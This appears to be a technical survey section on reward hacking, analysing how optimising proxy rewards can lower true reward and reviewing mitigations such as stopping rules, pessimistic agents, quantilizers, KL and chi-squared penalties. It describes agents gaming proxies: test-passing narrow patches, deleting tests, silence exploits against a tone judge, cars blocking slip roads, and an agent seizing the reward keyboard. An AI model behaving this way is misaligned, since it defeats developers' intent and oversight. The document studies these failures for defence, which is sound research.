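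Training begins in the middle of the triangle, where each option has a probability of one third and the true return is 0.43. It moves in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest, which at first is the direction of the proxy itself. Because the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises as well. When the probability of handing in nothing reaches 0, the agent submits a full fix 47 per cent of the time and a narrow patch 53 per cent, for a true return of 0.63. From there, training can raise the proxy return only by moving along the edge of the triangle towards the narrow patch. This raises the proxy return from 0.95 to 1 but lowers the true return to 0.30.

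Larger problems work the same way, but the occupancy measures form a solid with many dimensions and many flat faces. The training path bends each time it reaches a new face, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. Later stretches therefore point further away from the proxy's direction and are more likely to lower the true return. The true return can fall at a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to that face. In the toy case, the second angle is 5 degrees.

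Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments to find out how often the true return falls: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and processes with random transitions. In each environment, they drew two random rewards, treated the first as true, and made ten proxies by mixing in the second in different proportions. They then computed the policy for each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation pressure. In one version, they increased the pressure by shrinking a bonus for random behaviour. In another, the agent chose each action with a probability that rose exponentially with the action's long-run value, and they increased the pressure by making that rise steeper.

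The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of about 30,400 experiments. In the others, the policy at full optimisation pressure was as good as any reached earlier. The falls were larger for proxies at a wider angle to the true reward, and the true return tended to peak later for closer proxies. The number of states made no significant difference, which suggests that the effect does not fade in bigger problems. But the 19.3 per cent depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards. Developers do not write proxies by adding random noise to the true reward, so the figure shows that falls are common but does not estimate how often they happen in practice.

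### When to stop training

If a developer can state a limit θ on the angle, she can tell which training steps are safe. Let b be the part of the proxy that lies along permitted directions, and suppose that the next step makes an angle φ with it. The proxy gain per unit of distance is then |b| cos φ. The true reward may point up to θ further away from the step than the proxy does. The step can therefore lower the true return if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues tell her to stop before the first step for which

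(gain in proxy return)/(distance moved in occupancy) < |b| sin θ.

The theorem states this inequality correctly, but the paper's pseudocode reverses it. Until the stopping point, no true reward within the limit can have fallen. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, the policy at the stopping point also has the highest worst-case return of any policy on the path.

In the toy case, |b| is 0.78 and sin 48° is 0.74, so the threshold is 0.58. The first stretch of training gains 0.78 per unit of distance, and the stretch along the edge gains only 0.07. The rule therefore stops training at the edge, where the true return is 0.63, instead of letting it continue until the true return falls to 0.30.

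Stopping there prevents the fall but leaves a regret of 0.37, because the best policy always submits a full fix and earns 1. Caution also lowers the return when the proxy is right. If the tests gave exactly the true rewards and the developer still allowed for an error of 48 degrees, training would stop when the agent submits full fixes 77 per cent of the time. The true return would then be 0.84, with the other 0.16 lost to her conservative margin.

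Karwowski and colleagues repeated their experiments with the stopping rule and gave it the correct angle each time, which they knew because they had made both rewards. No fall occurred in any run. The average loss of true reward from stopping early was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the type of environment:

| Environment | Average true reward lost |
|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% |
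| Trees | 20–21% |
| Grids | 29–31% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% |

Losses varied widely around these averages. With random transitions, at least half of the runs lost about 0.1 per cent or less, while the worst lost nearly everything. In some runs the loss was negative, meaning that stopping early left the policy with more true reward. Losses were smaller when θ was small. Most runs would not have shown a fall anyway, so the rule often gave up reward without preventing one. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

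A second method searches among all policies and not only those on the training path. It picks the policy that maximises

(component of the occupancy along the proxy) − tan θ × (component at right angles to it).

The first component certainly has positive value if θ is below 90 degrees, but the second might be bad for the developer, so the objective penalizes it. In the toy case with θ = 48°, this method chooses the same policy as the stopping rule. Like other worst-case planning over rewards, it needs a point at which all the candidate rewards agree. Here that point is the policy that gives each option probability one third.

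This protection depends on the true angle being no larger than the stated limit θ. If it is larger, Karwowski and colleagues warn, the true return may in the worst case fall as far as it would without the rule. In the toy case, a developer who stated a limit of 5 degrees would get a threshold of 0.068. The stretch along the edge gains 0.071, which is above that threshold, so training would continue to the narrow patch, where the true return is 0.30. A limit that is too large, or a training method whose gains per unit of distance sometimes increase, is less serious because it can only make training stop at a worse point than necessary.

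Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle θ from the amount of training data behind a learned reward, or by having experts grade behaviour. The estimate has to cover every direction the policy could move in. For example, if the experts grade only full fixes and empty submissions, the measured angle is 0.

Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure for developers who can keep getting better information. It starts with a rough proxy and a wide limit, and requests a more accurate proxy with a smaller limit whenever the next step could lower some possible true reward. They prove that the procedure ends at the best policy if the limits are always correct and shrink towards 0. It uses experts' effort when the remaining doubt matters, but nobody can run it exactly on a large system, because the calculations need the policy's full occupancy measure and the shape of the set of all such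 measures.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The stopping rule assumes that the developer knows how the environment behaves. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop this assumption and ask how an agent could avoid disasters that its designers cannot describe. Their idealised agent assigns probabilities to a large collection of *world-models*. Each world-model predicts the next observation and reward from the full history, so the models can differ both in how the environment behaves and in what the reward depends on.

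At each step, the agent ranks the world-models by the probability it assigns them and selects the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over the selected models. Suppose there are four models with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and β is 0.95. The first two total only 0.90, so the agent adds the third, plans for the worst case among those three, and ignores the fourth.

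An agent that plans for the worst case would avoid anything new and might learn very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can be a person or a policy the designers already trust. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the return that mentor would get in that world. It lets the mentor choose the next action if this return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case return is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to 0. They give no limit on how long this takes.

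Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the agent's first deletion of a test file. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time, although the mentor might. The designers do not have to define E or even be able to recognise it.

The number w is the initial probability of a world-model that I will call the trap. The trap behaves exactly like the real world until E happens, and from then on it gives no reward. Because the trap and the true model predict the same observations until E happens, no evidence before then can lower the trap's probability relative to the true model's. The true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. If the trap's probability is always above 1 − β, the agent cannot leave it out, because the models it omits have a total probability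 below 1 − β. Every plan that causes E then has a worst-case return of 0. The agent picks a plan with a positive worst-case return if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

The formula also determines how pessimistic the agent must be. Cohen and Hutter write w as the initial probability of the true model times a factor c for adding the event. They point out that a long period of acting under the mentor can make the initial probability large. This does not change c. Under a common kind of prior, each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its probability. If E takes 20 extra bits, c is about one in a million, and a 95 per cent guarantee requires a β of about 0.99999995 even when the agent is otherwise almost sure of the true model. Events that take longer to describe require a β still closer to 1. Designers cannot work out c for an event they have not thought of.

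The proof also requires the agent's world-models to include the true environment and its trap versions. Cohen and Hutter can make this a very weak assumption by including an enormous class of computable models, but then nobody can calculate the agent's beliefs. Planning is just as impractical, because their algorithm, as written, lists every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon that depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an accuracy of 0.01, two actions, one observation and two rewards, it would list about 10²⁷⁶ sequences. A developer could use a much smaller class of models, but the proof would then depend mostly on the assumption that this class contains the true environment.

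The part of the paper most relevant to reward hacking is an informal argument. Suppose that in one world-model the reward depends on the number an operator types into a computer, and in another it depends on whether the operator is satisfied. Both fit everything the agent has seen. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models assigns this plan no more value than it has under the second model, which is presumably very little. Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter, and the argument fails if the second model falls outside the share β.

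A further result shows that a pessimistic agent does not merely copy its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. Cohen and Hutter define the event E as an observer becoming 99 per cent certain that the choices are biased. E would have been unlikely if the mentor had made every choice, but with the agent it is certain to happen eventually. If the safety theorem covers this E, both results can hold at a very high β only if the mentor usually makes the final choice that convinces the observer. The agent can therefore bring an unprecedented event to within one step of happening and leave that step to the mentor.

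### What sets the size of a margin

In methods that learn from data, a confidence level determines the size of the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a research paper with the same main title as Grand-Clément's notes, uses a record of past behaviour to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a preset probability. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. The resulting margin covers sampling error in the listed parameters. Both the region and the margin shrink as data accumulate, even if the list is incomplete.

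Cohen and Hutter raise a related objection to the robust planning of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui. A planner that knows all the transition probabilities to within a small error must already have observed every state, including the failures the plan is supposed to avoid.

The toy case shows what happens when a developer derives θ from the error she knows about. Suppose she has discovered the unreliable test but believes that any patch that passes removes the bug. She therefore assumes that the full fix and the narrow patch both have a true reward of 1, and the angle between this assumed reward and the proxy is 5.2 degrees. If she sets θ to that angle, the stopping rule lets training continue along the edge towards the narrow patch, because the move loses nothing under her assumed reward, but the actual true return falls to 0.30.

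A larger known error would give her a larger margin but no more protection. If the unreliable test failed half of all full fixes, the same reasoning would give a limit of 30 degrees, and training would again continue to the narrow patch. In either case, one extra degree would have stopped training at the edge, so some slack beyond the known errors can be valuable. But the amount she needs depends on the error she has missed. One degree might not be enough if the narrow patch earned more on the tests, or if the triangle had other corners. She can calculate how much return she would lose with a wider limit if the proxy were right, but she cannot work out from her known errors how wide the limit has to be.

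## Keeping the policy close to trusted behaviour

A developer who cannot say how wrong her proxy reward might be can instead limit how far optimisation moves the policy from behaviour she already trusts. To do this, she needs a reference policy that rarely does harm, such as people's recorded behaviour or the model before reinforcement learning, and a measure of how far the new policy has moved from it.

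### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for such a limit, the *quantilizer*. It ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the reference policy. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the reference policy might take.

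Write P₀(a) for the probability of action a under the reference policy. An action in the top fraction has its probability divided by q, and every action below it gets probability 0, so the quantilizer's probability P(a) is never more than P₀(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any harm, zero or positive, that the proxy overlooks. Then

Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P₀(a) × c(a),

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. The developer does not have to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. She only has to know that the reference policy causes so little of it that she could bear 1/q times as much. Taylor also proves that, among strategies that respect this limit, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward.

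Suppose the reference policy picks at random in the example of 1,000 plans, where the one disastrous plan tops the proxy ranking. With q = 0.1, the chance of choosing the bad plan rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, whereas a maximiser would choose it for certain. If the ordinary plans have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the proxy ranks them correctly, the expected true value rises from 0.49 under the reference policy to 0.89. But with q = 0.01, the chance of choosing the bad plan is 1 in 10, and the expected value falls to 0.40, which is worse than picking at random. The best q here is about 0.11, but calculating it requires knowing how bad the bad plan is.

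Best-of-N sampling caps harm in a similar way. The system can choose an answer only if it draws it, and the chance of drawing it in N attempts is at most N times its reference probability, so best-of-10 has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. A softer version spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this version on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice. Some settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by about 8 to 9 percentage points, from 43.8 per cent with the unsteered policy, but very soft selection lost most of that gain.

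Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose a coding agent takes 20 actions and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks each one separately. Each choice can double the probability of an action, so a harmful sequence of 20 actions can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the reference policy. Drawing from the better half of complete runs would limit the increase to a factor of 2, but the developer would have to sample and score complete runs.

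The quantilizer's guarantee can also fail when the proxy overlooks benefits. Suppose that, in ways the tests miss, half the programmers in the reference data improve a project by 10 each time and the other half damage it by the same amount. On average they do no hidden harm. If the damaging half scores slightly higher on the tests, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 copies only them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the guarantee requires a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. If the proxy can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only pure imitation guarantees anything.

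Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. A car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning, and a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring human runs. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the one clear improvement over imitation came on a task that the guarantee did not cover.

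### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually apply a softer limit. They train the policy to maximise

expected proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL divergence here is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(probability under the policy/probability under the reference policy). With natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*. The best policy for this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

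P₀(y) × exp(U(y)/β),

where U is the proxy reward.

Unlike a quantilizer, this formula puts no fixed cap on how much more likely an answer can become. In the 1,000-plan example, if the proxy equals the true value for every ordinary plan, the bad plan's probability is 8 per cent at β = 1 and 87 per cent at β = 0.5. A safe β therefore depends on the size of the largest errors, which the developer does not know.

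The penalty also averages a logarithm, so a policy pays little for doing something very improbable once in a while. Kwa and colleagues turn this into a construction. Choose a high score t, and raise the total probability of all answers that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, because answers worth more than t now turn up c/t of the time. The KL divergence is roughly

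(c/t) × log[(c/t)/P₀(score above t)].

If the scores are heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the whole cost shrinks to 0 as t grows.

For example, suppose the proxy score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the average score rises by 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, it rises by the same amount at a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats. The second policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy 99.99 per cent of the time. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true reward is light-tailed, this policy's average true reward hardly changes. If c grows slowly as t increases, a policy can reach any average proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to 0.

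Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for language models too. The proof uses the facts that a model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

When scores have light tails, a policy that stays very close to the reference policy can't raise the average score by much. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, a policy with a KL divergence of d nats from it can raise the average by at most √(2d). A rise of 15 therefore requires at least 112.5 nats, and a divergence of 0.0024 nats allows a rise of at most about 0.07.

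With light-tailed errors that are also independent of the true reward, Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Since U = V + X (true reward plus error), the factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so the optimal policy shifts V exactly as far as it would if the developer had trained on V itself with the same β. If V is standard normal, its average becomes 1/β, which grows without limit as she relaxes the penalty. The error shifts as well and uses up KL divergence, but it does not reduce the true reward. (The tails have to fall faster than exponentially. With exactly exponential errors, the objective has no maximum once β is small enough.)

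The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist within any KL limit, but not whether training finds them. For a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both keep growing, possibly along with the true reward. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the KL divergence near a target. Once the average proxy reward is large, a policy under such a limit can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can stay within the limit by giving up quality in its ordinary answers.

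A bounded reward would prevent the problem, but it can introduce another error. If a trading agent's rewards have upper and lower limits, it has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond them. Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more severely, and proves that the proxy reward then cannot grow without limit at a fixed budget. The theorem covers tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−xᵏ) for some positive k, which includes some heavy tails but not those that fall as 1/x³.

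### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, Starling and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Kwa and colleagues also used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. On these sequences, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and were consistent with either light or heavy tails.

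Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so they also searched for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. The best one they found scored about 2.6 points above the average for the chat model's own texts, but the chat model's probability of writing it was about e^−1340. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. Favouring the chat model's higher-scoring answers would raise the reward far more for the same KL divergence.

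This is fair evidence that nobody could apply the construction to Starling with little compute using that search method. A stronger search might still succeed, because this one covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Both models are also small, and a reward computed in another way could have different tails, as trading profits do, which are heavy-tailed. Because errors in practice probably also depend on quality, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

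### Comparing what policies do over time

When an agent acts over many steps, the usual penalty compares action probabilities at each step. *Correlated Proxies* gives an example in which this penalty fails. A simulated controller doses insulin for patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. After training, the controller gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, so the action probabilities stay close. But the small reductions add up, and the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a limit on the loss of true reward.

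They instead penalise differences in the occupancy measure, using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This divergence is the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's occupancy, minus 1. It therefore equals C − 1, where C is the coverage in the earlier error bounds.

A guarantee follows from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. The proxy then equals r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × W, where W also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of W by at most √χ². Therefore

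gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

with both gains measured in standard deviations. The developer can maximise the right-hand side by training on the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. If the right-hand side comes out above 0, the true reward must have risen.

In the toy coding case, suppose the reference policy submits a full fix 49.5 per cent of the time, a narrow patch 1 per cent of the time and nothing the rest of the time. Both kinds of patch score 1 on the tests, r is about 0.99, and λ is about 0.07. A policy that always submits a full fix has a √χ² of about 1, so its penalised score is 0.93. A policy that always submits the narrow patch has a √χ² of almost 10, so its penalised score is 0.31. The tests rate the two policies equally, but the first has a higher penalised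 score because full fixes are common in the reference behaviour and narrow patches are rare.

However, λ depends on r, and the developer has to estimate r by grading runs. If she grades 100 of them, she has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no narrow patch. She would then estimate that r is 1 and set the penalty to 0.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings. In one, a few self-driving cars in simulated traffic earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles, although the aim was to shorten journeys. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the slip roads, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The other settings were a simulated pandemic, the insulin controller, a language model trained with a reward model, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. For the language model, a larger reward model served as the true reward.

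The researchers estimated the divergence in large environments by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
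|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy of states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy on every task. The occupancy penalty did best among the methods in this table that used the proxy, with its largest advantage on the insulin task. For the language model, the two kinds of penalty differ only in that one uses χ² and the other KL, because each answer is a single action with no later states to compare. The choice of occupancy measure also matters, since a χ² penalty on states alone did worse on traffic than a χ² penalty on actions (−2.18 against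 −1.29).

These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in use, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer cannot do. They also report that the χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which matters more in practice. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework and turns it into a worst-case planning problem.

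Kwa and colleagues point out that heavy tails remain a problem when the KL penalty is applied to occupancies instead of action probabilities. The χ² divergence helps because it averages the probability ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm. In the 1/x³ example, increasing t from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0024 nats but raises the χ² divergence from about 100,000 to about 10 million.

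### When the reference is only an imitation

A developer may trust a group of people, but she can't use their policy directly in training. She uses a network that has learned to imitate them, and a policy that is close to the imitation can still be far from the people's policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simple case. Suppose the people never delete a test file, but the imitation, which has seen limited data, assigns deletion a probability of 1 in 10,000. By the usual training objective, it is an excellent imitation. A policy that copies it exactly has a KL divergence of 0 from the imitation and an infinite KL divergence from the people's policy.

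Reinforcement learning can then exploit that small probability. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. Each model has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E first occurs, and from then on maximises the proxy reward. As with the trap that made Cohen and Hutter's agent careful, no evidence from before E can lower the twin's weight relative to the original's. If describing the switch takes 30 extra bits, the imitator must give the twin at least about 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight. After E, a policy can therefore pursue the proxy reward indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats, even if the real people would never behave that way.

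More data helps little, because it rules out only twins whose event has already happened, and some simple event is nearly always still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

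To test whether real models behave similarly, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent received reward when a separate model judged the student's replies positive in tone. The agent's architecture limited the total KL divergence over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats.

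The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher stays silent, the student's replies become empty too, and the judge gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent reliably established this silence and also switched to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation and so earned more reward. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

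With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference policy does in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts above the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token but at least as large a share of empty replies, so a low divergence per token is weak evidence that a policy will behave well over a long run.

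The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a policy can steer an imitation of people into a simple pattern those people would avoid, while diverging only slightly from the imitation. But the pattern was silence, which is not a disaster, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. There were also only three agents at each budget, after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little.

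They do not blame the choice of KL divergence, because total variation distance works worse. Total variation distance measures the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, so with a limit of 0.1, a policy could choose a disastrous plan almost 10 per cent of the time even if the reference policy never chose it. Any finite KL limit would rule out that plan, because it forbids actions that have probability 0 under the reference policy.

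They fix this by changing the imitator. At each step, it keeps a set of the most plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. If three models give probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55 to opening a file, the imitator uses 0.5. If they give 0.001, 0.0001 and 0 to deleting a test, it uses 0, and no policy within a finite KL divergence of the imitator can delete the test. The imitator's probabilities may now add up to less than 1, and the agent can ask a person for help with the remaining probability.

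If the true model of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. If the true model was among the initial candidates, the plausibility threshold can be set so that it stays in the set forever with any chosen probability below 1. A related result limits how often the imitator has to ask when it is used on its own. The cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so these probabilities go to 0.

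Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator or a faithful approximation, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it. An ensemble of networks might replace the set of models, but they hesitate to recommend using an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. If every network in the ensemble gives a harmful action some probability, the minimum of those probabilities is also above zero.

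### What the reference policy has to supply

Each of these methods gives reason to trust the trained policy only if the reference policy is trustworthy. If a coding model already alters tests in 2 per cent of its runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do so in 20 per cent. A pretrained language model has learned from all sorts of text, so a developer who uses it as the reference has no guarantee that its rare behaviour is harmless.

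The reference policy must also sometimes do what the developer wants. Suppose it solves a hard bug once in 1,000 runs. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can solve it in at most 1 run in 100, because the limit on harmful actions also applies to good ones. Always solving the bug requires a KL limit of at least log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. But that limit also allows a policy that always produces a harmful patch the reference policy writes once in 1,000 runs. The developer therefore still relies on the proxy to reward good rare behaviour more than bad.

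Keeping the policy close to trusted behaviour limits improvement much more in some tasks than in others. In the insulin experiment, training with the occupancy penalty achieved 86 per cent of the improvement over the reference policy that training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic experiment it achieved only 11 per cent. A penalty can also be unnecessary once the reward is cautious enough. Xu and colleagues found that training with their pessimistic reward model produced better summaries without one. Cohen and colleagues accept that any such limit may hold back a system that could far surpass people, and aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

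Developers have to choose how closely to hold the policy to its reference model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) assumes that the reference model and the proxy are both imperfect, and sets the balance between them using a small sample of answers with trusted scores. Developers can then directly estimate the true reward at each setting for the kinds of answer in the sample.

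## When the true reward is outside the hypotheses

Error bounds, learned distributions over rewards, worst-case plans and penalties for leaving trusted behaviour all give guarantees that rest on an assumption about what the truth can be like. A sceptic can argue against relying on them in four steps:

1. A developer computes every error bound within a hypothesis class and an error model.
2. If there is a specification gap that she does not understand, she has no assurance that the true reward is in the class or that the errors follow the model.
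3. Strong optimisation favours behaviour that the proxy overrates, and so behaviour on which the proxy and the true reward come apart.
4. Training may therefore lead to behaviour for which the bound fails, which is the behaviour she needed it for.

### How well the argument holds up

Quantilizers and conformal bands replace an assumption about the reward with one about behaviour. A quantilizer requires a reference policy that does little harm, and a conformal band requires new answers to come from the same source as the old ones. This can be an improvement, because a developer can observe what a reference policy does.

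The true reward may well be in the developer's hypothesis class even if she does not know that it is, and slack in the bound may cover an error she missed, so the conclusion is only that the bound may fail. When rewards are learned from people, however, there are positive reasons to doubt that the class contains the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes all raters judge in the same way. Suppose 60 per cent of raters always prefer the shorter of two answers and 40 per cent always prefer the longer. The fitted model scores the shorter answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which represents a mild preference that none of the raters has.

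The third step is the easiest to overstate. Shang and colleagues showed that short training runs can leave very rare errors almost unexploited, and in most of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues the true return never fell. The step holds when optimisation is strong and the errors are either heavy-tailed or dependent on how good the behaviour is. Nobody has a general test for which case applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists, among the field's open problems, the conditions under which optimising a proxy stays safe.

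The conclusion is valid but weak, because neither the probability of a failure nor its size can be derived from it. A gap is harmless if the proxy underrates the behaviour in question and good policies don't need that behaviour. To weigh the danger against the drawbacks of more caution, the developer would have to estimate the probability that the bound is wrong. It does follow that a narrow interval is not in itself a reason for confidence. Bayesian learning does not guarantee that more data will expose a wrong hypothesis class.

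### Beliefs when every candidate is wrong

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on a set of parameter values as data accumulate. The set depends on the model, the values the prior allows and the actual distribution of the data. If the model is correct, the set contains only the true value. If it is incorrect, beliefs typically concentrate on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, as Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) explain in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. That candidate can still be badly wrong about what the developer cares about.

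Suppose the developer in the toy coding case assumes that all patches that pass the tests have the same true reward, and that any variation in reviewers' grades is noise. Of the passing patches she has had graded, 90 per cent are full fixes, worth 1, and 10 per cent are narrow patches, worth 0.3. The average grade is 0.93, so her estimate for every passing patch approaches that value. The grades have a standard deviation of 0.21, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.04 after 100 grades and ±0.004 after 10,000. Even with the narrower interval, she still overestimates the reward of narrow patches by about 0.63.

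The least wrong candidate also changes when the agent's behavior changes. If training leads the agent to write only narrow patches and she fits the same model to new grades, her belief will concentrate on 0.3, which is wrong for full fixes. She could discover the mistake by plotting the original grades, which form two clusters. If her sample contained no narrow patches, the plot would show nothing unusual.

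Even when the least wrong candidate is right about the quantity of interest, the interval around its estimate can have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of estimating an average while assuming that the data have a standard deviation of 1. The resulting 95 per cent interval contains the true average only about 49 per cent of the time if the actual standard deviation is 3, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time if it is 0.5. More data narrows the interval but leaves these percentages unchanged.

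Berk showed that the final set can contain several values, and that beliefs may then never converge to a fixed distribution over them. Suppose reviewers accept half of a certain kind of patch, and the developer's only two candidates put the rate at 40 and 60 per cent, so both are equally wrong. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each rejection divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 reviews, acceptances and rejections typically differ by about 32, which puts the odds at about 430,000 to 1 in favour of one of the candidates. The developer will be almost certain of one candidate most of the time, and as reviews continue she will sometimes become almost certain of the other.

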